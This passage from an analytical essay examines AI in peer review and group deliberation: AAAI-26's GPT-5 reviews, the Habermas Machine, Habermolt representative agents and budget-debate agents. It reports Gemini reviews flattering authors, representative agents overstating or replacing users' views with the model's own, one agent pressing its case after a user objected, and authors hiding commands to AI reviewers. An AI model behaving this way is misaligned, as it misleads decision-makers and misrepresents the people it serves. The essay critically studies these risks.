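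This timing protected the independence of the reviewers better than that of the senior members. If an AI review wrongly claimed in Phase 1 that a proof contained an error, the human reviewers and the authors could not correct the claim before the decision, because they had not seen it. Only the senior member and the area chair could catch the mistake, and the senior member had five days between the deadlines for human reviews and for a recommendation.

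Senior members also received an AI-written summary of each paper's discussion, which set out where the reviews agreed and differed. Reviewers and authors could not see this summary, so they could not object if it misrepresented them. It contained no rating, but what it emphasized could still affect the decision. Biswas and colleagues evaluate the reviews but report no results for the summaries.

### How the system wrote its reviews

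The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. OpenAI donated the computing credits. Software first converted each paper into a text format that preserved its equations and tables, because the model had misread some of them in early tests.

The model then examined each paper in five stages:

- the story, meaning the problem, the claimed contribution and the evidence for it
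- the clarity of the presentation
- the experiments and other evaluations
- the correctness of equations, proofs and algorithms
- the significance of the work compared with earlier publications

The AI system could run code to check experiments and mathematics, and search the web for related papers. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The final version contained a synopsis, a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and references.

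### What the organisers found

The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, both human and AI, and received 5,834 responses. Of these, 2,009 were about AI reviews, so they covered at most 9% of the AI reviews. Participation was voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to +2, the largest differences were 0.67 for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising points they had not considered. They rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

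Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly.

The organisers also tested the system on 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Another AI model created 783 altered versions of these papers, each with one inserted error. The table shows how often the full system found the error, compared with its underlying model given a single instruction to write a review.

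| Type of error | Single instruction | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The staged process helped, but the system still missed more than a third of the errors. On significance, the final review caught fewer errors than the specialist stage, which had caught 53%, so some valid criticisms were lost when the system wrote the final review. The test also included some trivial errors. Two people checked a sample of 35 and agreed that 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to catch. The test counted only whether a review found the planted error, not how often the system criticised something correct.

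### Whether leaving out the score worked

An AI can recommend a paper without giving it a score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports how often phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" appeared in reviews of conference papers. These phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, although the instructions did not require a decision. They appeared in 44 of 192 human reviews.

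AAAI told its system not to make recommendations, so its reviews may have contained fewer of these phrases, but the organisers have not published a count, and their list of automated checks does not include one for implied recommendations. A reader could also infer a verdict from a review's balance of points, for instance if it listed two minor strengths and six serious flaws.

The organisers did not measure whether human scores, discussions or acceptances moved towards the AI reviews. Their only evidence of influence comes from a survey question, on which 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper and 55.6% said it had not.

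That answer is weak evidence about the people who made the recommendations, because only 129 of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews came from senior members and area chairs. Reviewers also received the survey as soon as they could see the AI review, which was after the decision for rejected papers and before the discussion for the others. Anyone who answered immediately could not report a later change of mind.

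Every paper received an AI review, so the organisers had no comparison group. A better test would randomly assign each paper no AI review, an AI review without a score, or the same kind of review with a score. If human scores moved further towards the AI's opinion when its review included a score, that would show that withholding the score limits the AI's influence.

Studies of other conferences give indirect evidence. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises an analysis of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which found that AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) notes that borderline papers with AI-assisted reviews were more likely to be accepted. The reviewers in these cases used AI but submitted the scores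 themselves, so the result does not show what effect an unscored AI review would have.

At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a complete ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed their use for understanding papers and polishing text. Acceptance rates were almost the same under the two policies (27.0% and 26.5%), as were average scores (3.31 and 3.32). This suggests that limited help need not change decisions overall, although it could still have helped or hurt individual papers. The experiment did not test official AI reviews that contain their own criticisms.

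The ICML study also shows that a rule that applies only to the official AI can miss reviewers' own use of AI. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the complete ban admitted to using a language model. A reviewer at AAAI could likewise have asked a chatbot for a score and submitted it as their own, and the conference would have counted it as a human judgement.

### Objections and the organisers' replies

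Some survey respondents feared that AI reviews would mislead the people making decisions. Invented references, a well-known problem with language models, were rare. The organisers found only one faulty reference among the 1,356 in 100 AI reviews, and it cited a real paper with the wrong venue. Misread equations and tables were a bigger problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, found that AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the best-rated human reviewer, but their correct points were more often significant and well supported. These stronger points could make the mistakes harder to notice.

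AAAI replied that people would make every decision and that reviewers could report problems to senior members. The organisers could then regenerate or remove a faulty review. Authors could also reply to the AI review. The AI would not revise it, but the human reviewers would see the reply. These safeguards work only if someone notices the error, and authors whose papers were rejected in Phase 1 could not reply until it was too late.

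Reviewers might also copy the AI's judgement. AAAI forbade them to duplicate content from other reviews, but they could say they agreed with it. The delay in showing them the AI review did more to protect their independence, because they had already committed to a written opinion. AAAI has kept this delay for its 2027 conference, where the AI review again has no rating and is given no formal role beyond being visible. The call for papers does not make clear whether senior members still see it before Phase 1 rejections.

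In 2026, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) went further by offering authors AI feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool. Reviewers and chairs could not see the feedback, so it could help improve a paper without directly influencing their judgment.

Authors may also start writing to please the AI reviewer. AAAI told them they needed no special formatting or style, did not let them test papers on the system before submission, and kept the system's exact instructions secret. It also screened papers for hidden commands to the AI, and its 2027 rules list such commands as a punishable offence. But authors can appeal to an AI's preferences without hiding anything. In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. Without a score, authors have no number to aim for, but they may still gain from a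 more favourable review.

Some respondents objected on principle that AI reviews undermine trust and the human effort that gives peer review its value. Others feared that researchers would lose their reviewing skills. Both objections apply even when the AI gives no score.

### Agents4Science, where the AI's score counted

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 for papers written mainly by AI, gave AI reviewers much more power. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Only the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

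The AI scores therefore eliminated 174 papers, more than two-thirds, before any human expert reviewed them. The organisers chose the threshold and made the final selection, but the three models together held a decision right over papers below the threshold.

Scores depended heavily on the model. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. On the 79 papers that people also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini's score still made up a third of every average. The organisers also found that Gemini's reviews flattered authors. One review described a paper as "groundbreaking", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper presented only favourable results.

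These comparisons cover only papers that the AI reviewers passed. Human experts did not assess the other 174, so the number of good papers among them is unknown. AAAI's approach avoids this problem because people review every paper, but it does not reduce their work.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an AI could reject papers that are unclear or contain basic errors of reasoning, while people would judge and rank the ideas in the rest. The AI would have a veto, but on narrower grounds than at Agents4Science. The proposal makes this step optional because some conferences will not let an AI reject papers.

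## An AI that drafts the group's statement: the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, writes text for people to comment on, whereas the AI reviewers at AAAI-26 commented on text that people had written. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built the system and tested it on British political questions. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. The machine has no vote, but the group can choose only among statements the machine has drafted.

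### From five opinions to one statement

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never speak to each other. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion and the reasons for it, in 65 words on average, and sends it privately to the machine. Human mediators call this a caucus, in which they hear each side alone and then propose something everyone might accept.

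A version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, turns the opinions into 16 draft statements. The researchers had trained it further on statements that earlier participants rated highly. A second, much smaller model then predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.

The second model was trained on earlier participants' rankings. It gives every draft a score for each person. If draft A scores d points more than draft B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 73% for a gap of 1 and 51% for a gap of 0.04. The system then keeps only the order of the scores, so a preference that is barely more likely than not counts as much on the predicted ballot as one that is nearly certain.

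The Schulze method, a voting rule, picks a winner from the predicted ballots. It compares the drafts in pairs, and a draft that a majority prefers to each of the others wins. If the majorities run in a circle, their relative strength decides. Under this rule, similar drafts do not split the vote. Suppose three of five people want a lower voting age but each has a different favourite among three similar drafts, while the other two favour a single draft opposing it. If only first choices counted, the opposing draft would win with two votes. In paired comparisons, each of the three supporting drafts beats it by three to two.

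In the experiments, the system repeated this procedure to produce several statements. People ranked them, and the same voting rule chose a winner from these real rankings. Each person then wrote a private critique of the winner. The machine used the critiques to draft and filter revised statements, which people also ranked. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised winner. Each question took about 15 minutes. Everyone knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

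### Who holds which right

Participants have a voice through their opinions and critiques, and they rank the statements they are shown. The system holds the right to propose statements, which it uses both to draft them and to filter them. For each statement participants see, it drafts 16 and selects one through a process that resembles an election among the participants, although they do not vote in it.

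*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the researchers' later defence of the approach, reports that this simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. They found this by testing versions of the system with parts missing. A wrong prediction can therefore reduce a participant's influence without anyone noticing. The researchers acknowledge that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted ballots, which the 2024 procedure did not do.

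The real rankings are a partial check, because people can put a bad statement last. But they cannot add their own text or bring back a discarded draft, and one of the machine's statements always wins, even if people rate it poorly. The result is not binding, so the group's decision right covers only the wording of its own statement.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, with 439 participants in all, and picked one member of each group at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred their statements. In each discussion, the group saw one statement from its mediator and one from the machine, without a critique round. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

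The machine wrote each statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Its statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. According to the article's summary, the machine was also perceived as fairer, but the panel saw no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summed up the opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals, so the result is a poor guide to how the machine would compare with a skilled mediator.

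Another 1,692 people, in 349 groups, went through the full procedure. They preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. People may like a statement more because they worked on it, so the researchers ran a test with 245 participants, all of whom wrote critiques. The machine produced some statements using the critiques and others without them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the critiques improved the text.

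The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a proposition and the share that disagreed. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and one split three to two scores 20. Mediation raised agreement by about 8 points on average, the equivalent of one dissenter joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In the first set of groups, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

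Agreement did not change in 75 other groups, whose members read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement. But they did not talk to each other or write critiques, so this comparison cannot show whether the machine does better than an ordinary conversation. The gain in agreement also does not seem to depend on AI. Groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, and *habermas machine*, a critical reading of the study on the forum LessWrong, describes the human mediators as about equal to the machine on this measure.

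In 803 of the 1,047 discussions, the members disagreed at the outset. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%, so opinion moved towards the majority overall. The group statements, however, gave more weight to minority opinions after revision. To measure this, the researchers used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and placed each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

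Dissenters thus gained space in the statement while their side lost support in the group. Perhaps people who feel heard are more open to persuasion, or perhaps the dissenters gave way when they saw that they were outnumbered, as some of the teachers may have done in the AESER study. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, which favours the first explanation but does not prove it. The measure of minority influence is also rough, because it captures how far a statement leans towards one side but not whether the statement keeps the dissenters' reasons.

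The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement rose about as much as in the earlier experiments. On five questions, the groups also tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

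On asylum, a minority position had become a majority one, so it matters whether the machine caused the shift. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards the side that the machine's statements favoured and found no significant link. The estimate was positive but imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that real citizens' assemblies hear. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, in a sample description of the system, that the machine gives participants no information and relies on them to be informed already.

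### What researchers have tested since

These results date from 2023 and come from a language model that is now several generations old. A newer general model would not necessarily mediate better. Tessler and colleagues found that their small, specially trained model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did without such training, though Gemini 1.5 Pro is also long out of date.

Later tests have been less favourable to the method. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports simulations of a similar procedure on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, without human participants. The procedure did worse than generating several statements and keeping the best-scoring one, and it did not clearly improve as the number of drafts rose from 1 to 50. If that holds for other models, more drafts alone will not give people a better choice.

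Minorities may also fare worse in larger groups. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), several language models each summarised 300 opinions on a range of topics. All of them represented minority opinions less well than the rest, and the gap was 34 times as large as for randomly chosen opinions. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes one remedy, a different voting rule for the Habermas Machine that guarantees minority groups some influence, so that they can avoid the statements they dislike most.

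Tests of AI in live discussion give little sign that participants notice a benefit. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money among charities. They were equally satisfied with and without an AI facilitator, and felt no more heard with one. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes 24 Korean groups of three seniors and one junior. In some, an AI reworded the junior's messages and posted them as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe because the seniors discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine, so an AI can weaken a dissenter's view by restating it as its own.

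Outside the laboratory, governments mostly use AI for more modest tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) lists the most widespread uses as sorting and summarising comments, answering questions and translating.

### Why drafting is a form of power

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) sets out the standard model of what a drafter can gain. One person, the setter, makes a proposal, and the voters can only accept it or keep the status quo.

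Suppose the options lie on a line from 0 to 10, such as the amount a town might spend on a library. The status quo is 2, and the deciding voter prefers 5. She accepts any proposal closer to 5 than the status quo is, which means anything between 2 and 8. A drafter who has no vote and prefers 9 proposes just under 8 and gets it, an outcome far closer to 9 than to 5.

In general, if the voter's ideal is m and the status quo is q, the drafter can push the outcome almost to 2m − q. The table shows how this limit changes with the status quo when the voter still wants 5 and the drafter wants 9.

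| Status quo | Proposals the voter accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Between 0 and 10 | 9 |
| 2 | Between 2 and 8 | Just under 8 |
| 4 | Between 4 and 6 | Just under 6 |
| 7 | Between 3 and 7 | 7, because the drafter proposes nothing |

The drafter gains most when the status quo is bad, because a voter will then accept almost anything. In the last row, the drafter benefits from keeping the question off the agenda, which economists call gatekeeping.

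*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) assumes that a voter who is unsure what she wants judges a proposal by her best guess. If the draft's arguments move her guess from 5 to 5.5, the limit of what she will accept rises from 8 to 9, so the drafter gains two points for every point her guess moves. A voter who allows for the drafter's bias is harder to exploit. When she and the drafter are both certain to want a change in the same direction, the drafter does best to give her no information.

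In each of these cases the voter freely approves the result and is never worse off than under the status quo. High approval for a draft therefore shows that people prefer it to the alternatives they were offered, but not whether they would have liked a discarded draft more.

### What limits a drafter

Competition between drafters helps the voter. If a second drafter who prefers 4 can put a rival text on the ballot, each drafter gains by offering a text closer to 5 than the other's, and the outcome ends up near 5. But 16 drafts from one machine do not necessarily compete. If they all lie between 7 and 8, the voter can do no better than 7. The researchers say they did nothing to make the drafts diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates.

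Amendments help too, because any member could propose replacing 8 with 5, and a majority would agree. A critique is weaker than an amendment because a participant can object that 8 is too high, but the machine still writes the next version. Critiques worked in the experiments because the researchers had designed the system to win people's approval, and a drafter with another aim could ignore critiques.

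More rounds do not help if the same drafter controls all of them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) models a process in which each proposal that passes becomes the status quo for the next round. When the group is dividing something valuable, the agenda setter can play voters off against each other until at most one of them has anything left. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, voters who think ahead can greatly reduce a setter's power when the agenda consists only of amendments, but less so under other procedures common in Congress.

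*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that a drafter who is unsure what a voter will reject sometimes does best to offer a menu of options, from which the voter can often pick her favourite. The Habermas Machine's second model removes this uncertainty. Its predictions help a neutral mediator find a statement that people like, but they would also help a biased one find the least popular statement that people would still accept.

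A mediator need not have a preference of its own, though. If it aims only to satisfy the deciding voter, it proposes 5 straight away. The setter model also fits a group statement only loosely. Rosenthal (2012) writes in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, and a discussion of national pride has no obvious status quo or single scale.

Even so, a neutral mediator must choose whose dissatisfaction counts. Suppose five people want to spend 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10. A majority prefers 2 to any other amount. Minimising the total squared distance from everyone's wishes gives 3.6, the average. Minimising the distance for the least satisfied person gives 5.5. Each answer is defensible, and an earlier version of the machine allowed for both kinds of minimising. By using the Schulze method, the designers chose the majority's answer before the participants had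 written anything.

### Objections and the researchers' defence

Critics object that a search for agreement hides disagreement. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the example of people who disagree over whether to fund rural clinics or urban hospitals. An AI summary might report that they broadly agree on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of deliberation.

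In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the researchers reply that common ground can include an agreed account of where people differ. A statement such as "we agree on X but disagree on Y" would give the group an agenda for its next discussion. This answers the objection in principle, but the researchers trained and tested the machine on how well people liked its statements, and a vague sentence may please more people than an exact description of their disagreement. The researchers concede that in large groups, aiming for approval could produce short, bland texts.

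They propose working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect every statement at each stage. But a view held by one person at each table would have to survive three rounds of drafting. If each round preserved 80% of its weight, only about half would be left after all three.

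A second worry is that whoever designs the mediator steers the group. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), examines the idea of democracy that the designers built into the machine, including through their choice of training data and voting rule. Weinberg adds that private companies control most such tools and that no recognised standard exists for certifying them. The researchers who built the machine, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, regard the explicit voting rule as an advantage, since anyone can see how it weighs opinions and a community could choose another. This improves on asking a chatbot for a compromise because the counting is transparent, but the drafts and predicted ballots still come from models that participants cannot inspect.

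Participants might also try to steer the outcome. The machine treats every opinion as sincere, so someone might exaggerate their view to pull the group's statement closer to what they really want. The researchers call for tests of such tactics and do not know whether people would act in good faith if the outcome had real political consequences.

The objection about human agency is that people give something up when a machine mediates between them. An essay from Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* found, in a trial with residents of Camden in London, that participants needed to see each other on video to build such relationships. The Habermas Machine keeps people apart by design. Its builders accept that this reduces trust and empathy, but hope that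 people will write more honestly when nobody can judge them. They say it is an open question whether a group can carry out an agreement without that trust.

On control over the result, the builders argue that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise, revise and reject. The setter model shows why a right to reject is not enough when one drafter controls the options. The builders also suggest a safer arrangement, in which a human facilitator edits the machine's drafts before the group sees them. This returns part of the right to propose to a person, though a facilitator who is short of time may approve the drafts unread. In all these versions people still write their own opinions, a task that systems such as *Habermolt* pass to AI representatives.

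## AI representatives that deliberate for absent people: Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where each user has an AI agent that takes part in group deliberations for them, including deliberations the user may know nothing about. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, both software engineers, built it during a 2026 research fellowship. When they and three colleagues published the paper *Habermolt* in May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

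### From an interview to a group statement

Suppose a mother signs up while the site is hosting a deliberation on whether to ban social media for children under 15. Her agent, which runs on a language model, first gets to know her in a casual chat. It is instructed to ask one question at a time and to save what it learns about her values in a text file, which it uses as its memory for every topic.

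The interview can shape a person's view as well as record it. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys explain that a parent will lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

The mother also sets a schedule for the agent to look through the open deliberations. It joins those on which it judges that it knows enough about her, without asking her first. In each, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences, which must open with a clear claim and avoid words such as "however". If its memory gives no clear signal, it should say that it has no clear position. She can also send it into a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her on that topic.

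Next, her agent ranks candidate statements for the group that other agents have written. It can add one if it thinks an important position is missing. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks a winner from all the rankings. There are no rounds, so agents can join at any time. When an agent adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the other agents move it.

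Once a week, the site emails the mother about one thing her agent has done. A language model uses the agent's memory to choose the action that seems most likely to misrepresent her, so this check could miss an error in the memory itself. She can edit the opinion, withdraw it, or ask the agent to rewrite it, and the site then recalculates the winner.

### Borrowed rights

The agent uses three of the mother's rights. It uses her voice when it gives an opinion, her proposal right when it writes candidate statements, and her share of the decision right over the group's wording when it ranks statements. In the Habermas Machine, people give their own opinions and rankings, and the machine only does the drafting.

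Letting every agent write statements should limit the power of any single drafter. But the agents hosted by Habermolt all ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so their drafts may be similar, which would weaken that limit.

The agent may use these rights differently depending on the kind of representative it is meant to be. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes delegates, which mirror people's stated preferences, from trustees, which act in people's best interests even when the two diverge. Habermolt's instructions make its agents delegates. If the mother opposes a ban, a delegate must oppose it too, while a trustee could support it for her children's sake. She can check a delegate against her own views, but disagreeing with a trustee does not prove that it has failed her, so she has less control over what a trustee does in her name.

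### How faithful the agents were

*Habermolt* uses a definition from Jarrett and colleagues (2025), in which a faithful agent leads the group to the outcome that the person would have reached by taking part. Testing this directly would mean running a deliberation twice, once with the agents and once with the people themselves. *Habermolt* instead measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. If people hold different views but their agents express similar ones, some of the differences between the people have been lost.

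| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without involving the user | 766 | 0.745 |
| On an outside system connected to the site | 107 | 0.747 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of the agents had substantial memories, and longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. The researchers suspect that the opinions reflect the model's own view of a topic instead of the agent's information about its user.

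The evidence for this is suggestive. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who ask for one may already have more distinctive views. But the effect on a group's decision could be large. If the 36 agents that opened alike also preferred the same statement to all others, they would form a two-thirds majority, and that statement would win regardless of the other 18 agents' preferences.

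### Which statements won

The researchers compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations. Two AI judges assessed how well each statement represented the agents by comparing it with a statement that a single model wrote directly from the opinions. The judges also rated how easily a policymaker could act on each statement, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

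Habermolt's statements represented the agents best, winning 62% of comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other. They scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for actionability, although the agents had instructions to rank vague statements low. A single model that the researchers told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

*Habermolt* concludes that the two aims conflict, because naming an actor or a deadline will make a statement less acceptable to some agents. But the judges disagreed about how much less acceptable. The specific statements won 26% of comparisons according to the first judge and 87% according to the second, almost as many as Habermolt's own statements. No users rated the statements, so the results show what AI judges predicted the agents would accept.

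### When the person never looks

Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have read their agents' opinions and agreed with them, while others may never have looked, so the lack of revisions does not establish either approval or misrepresentation.

Users told their agents what to fix in only 12 exchanges, nine of which ended with a saved revision. Some users softened claims their agents had overstated, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. The agents' instructions banned hedging, which may have caused some of this overstatement. Other users added positions that the agent had left out or asked for simpler language. When one user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent conceded the point but still argued for world government, and the user gave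 up.

Correcting the memory changes only what the agent writes in future. If a mistake has already affected ten opinions, the user must find and correct each one. The agent is meant to save the user time, but the user has more to check when it writes more opinions.

An agent can validly speak for someone only if that person can at least instruct it, review what it says and revoke its permission. Habermolt provides all three safeguards, but they are weak when the user is inattentive. A general chat about a person's values gives the agent little guidance on a topic that never came up. People can review only what they know about, and withdrawing an opinion achieves little once others have acted on the result. Low and Duys accept that an agent whose user never returns comes to reflect the company that built its model. They also agree that predicting what someone would prefer is far from having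 a mandate to act for them.

*DAO-AI* (2025) shows that an AI can predict a group's decisions without having a mandate to make them. It tested an AI on proposals in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which let holders of a digital token vote on rules and spending. The AI's simulated votes matched the final outcome about 93% of the time, but no one had authorised it to vote for them.

### Recalling votes from a pool of AI agents

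One DAO took back voting power after a pool it supported turned to AI agents. In September 2024 Arbitrum, a blockchain network, lent the votes attached to 7 million of its tokens to a pool run by Event Horizon, to give people who owned few tokens a say. But a critic in *Event Horizon Updates* counted an average of 16 voters per proposal, while Event Horizon had estimated it could attract more than 2,600.

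Event Horizon then gave its users AI agents that voted in the pool. According to *The mission*, one of its updates, users could preview their agent's vote and intervene. Event Horizon also published the pool's results, including a vote in favour of a community events proposal, with a summary of the reasons behind 78 supporting votes. These posts do not show that an agent ever decided a binding vote.

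Curia, another participant in Arbitrum's governance, objected that the DAO had never approved the change to AI-driven voting. Token holders then voted to cut the loan to 100,000 tokens, and the other 6.9 million went back to the treasury, according to an update to *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*.

The pool's users could instruct and overrule their agents, but most of the voting power belonged to the DAO. When a person passes a borrowed right to an AI, the right's original owner may also have to agree.

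### Agents that argue over a budget

Habermolt's agents write and rank but do not talk to one another. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that do. Each agent interviews a person and then discusses with four other agents how to divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities include limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data.

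These agents have less authority than Habermolt's. They can speak for the person but don't submit a ranking, and their instructions forbid them to accept or reject a proposal on the person's behalf. A separate AI, the Policy Writer, revises the budget after each round and decides the final version.

The researchers first ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people. They measured each agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched the wishes of the person it represented. For example, if someone wanted to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group chose 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, 10% of the budget went to a different priority, so the match was 90 points.

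An agent had more influence if its person told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Speaking later also increased an agent's influence. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least.

In a second set of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's Gemini models, the final budget scored an average of 75.0 points for how well it matched a person's wishes. The budget of a group in which that person had no agent scored 68.8, a difference of 6.2 points. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent told to write 100 words instead of five would gain about 3.4 points. People who know how to instruct an agent would get this gain, which is more than half the benefit of having one.

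In the next experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting a budget: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to represent them, and giving an interview to a single AI that then wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single AI.

Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and speaking for oneself. That figure matches their longer questionnaire, but on the ten-point comparison, representation closed only a little over half of the gap. It closed 82% of the fairness gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

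Participants generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. Perhaps people value taking part for its own sake, which a more accurate agent could not provide. Some complained of having no agency, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". The study provides little evidence about discussion among people, because those who spoke for themselves were talking to AI agents. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans.

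### Whether agents drift towards the model's views

Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) found that AI agents playing political partisans drifted towards their underlying model's position as they debated. Anthis and colleagues cite this risk, but they measure influence by comparing the final budget with people's wishes, not with the model's own preferences, so they cannot tell whether the agents drifted.

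Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They put six agents with the profiles of Korean citizens in a group, three on each side of a policy question, and had them debate for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. They then had the same agents argue without seeing each other's messages. In five of the six models tested, the average number of agents on each side at the end was nearly the same as after a debate, so much of the movement did not depend on hearing other agents' arguments.

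On six of seven questions, groups also reached similar final positions whether the agents all started on one side, all started on the other or started evenly split. The groups usually moved towards the answer most agents had given when surveyed individually, which often differed from Korean public opinion.

More detailed profiles did not make the agents more accurate. Agents with a full life story missed the results of human surveys by 31 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for agents with only four demographic facts. Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 South Korean poll in which a panel deliberated on two nuclear reactors. These agents reproduced neither the panel's initial views nor how those views changed.

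Restating an agent's starting position in a single line made it change sides much less often during debate. Habermolt does something similar by including the agent's written opinion in the instructions for ranking. But if that opinion already reflects the model more than the user, repeating it only preserves the mistake.

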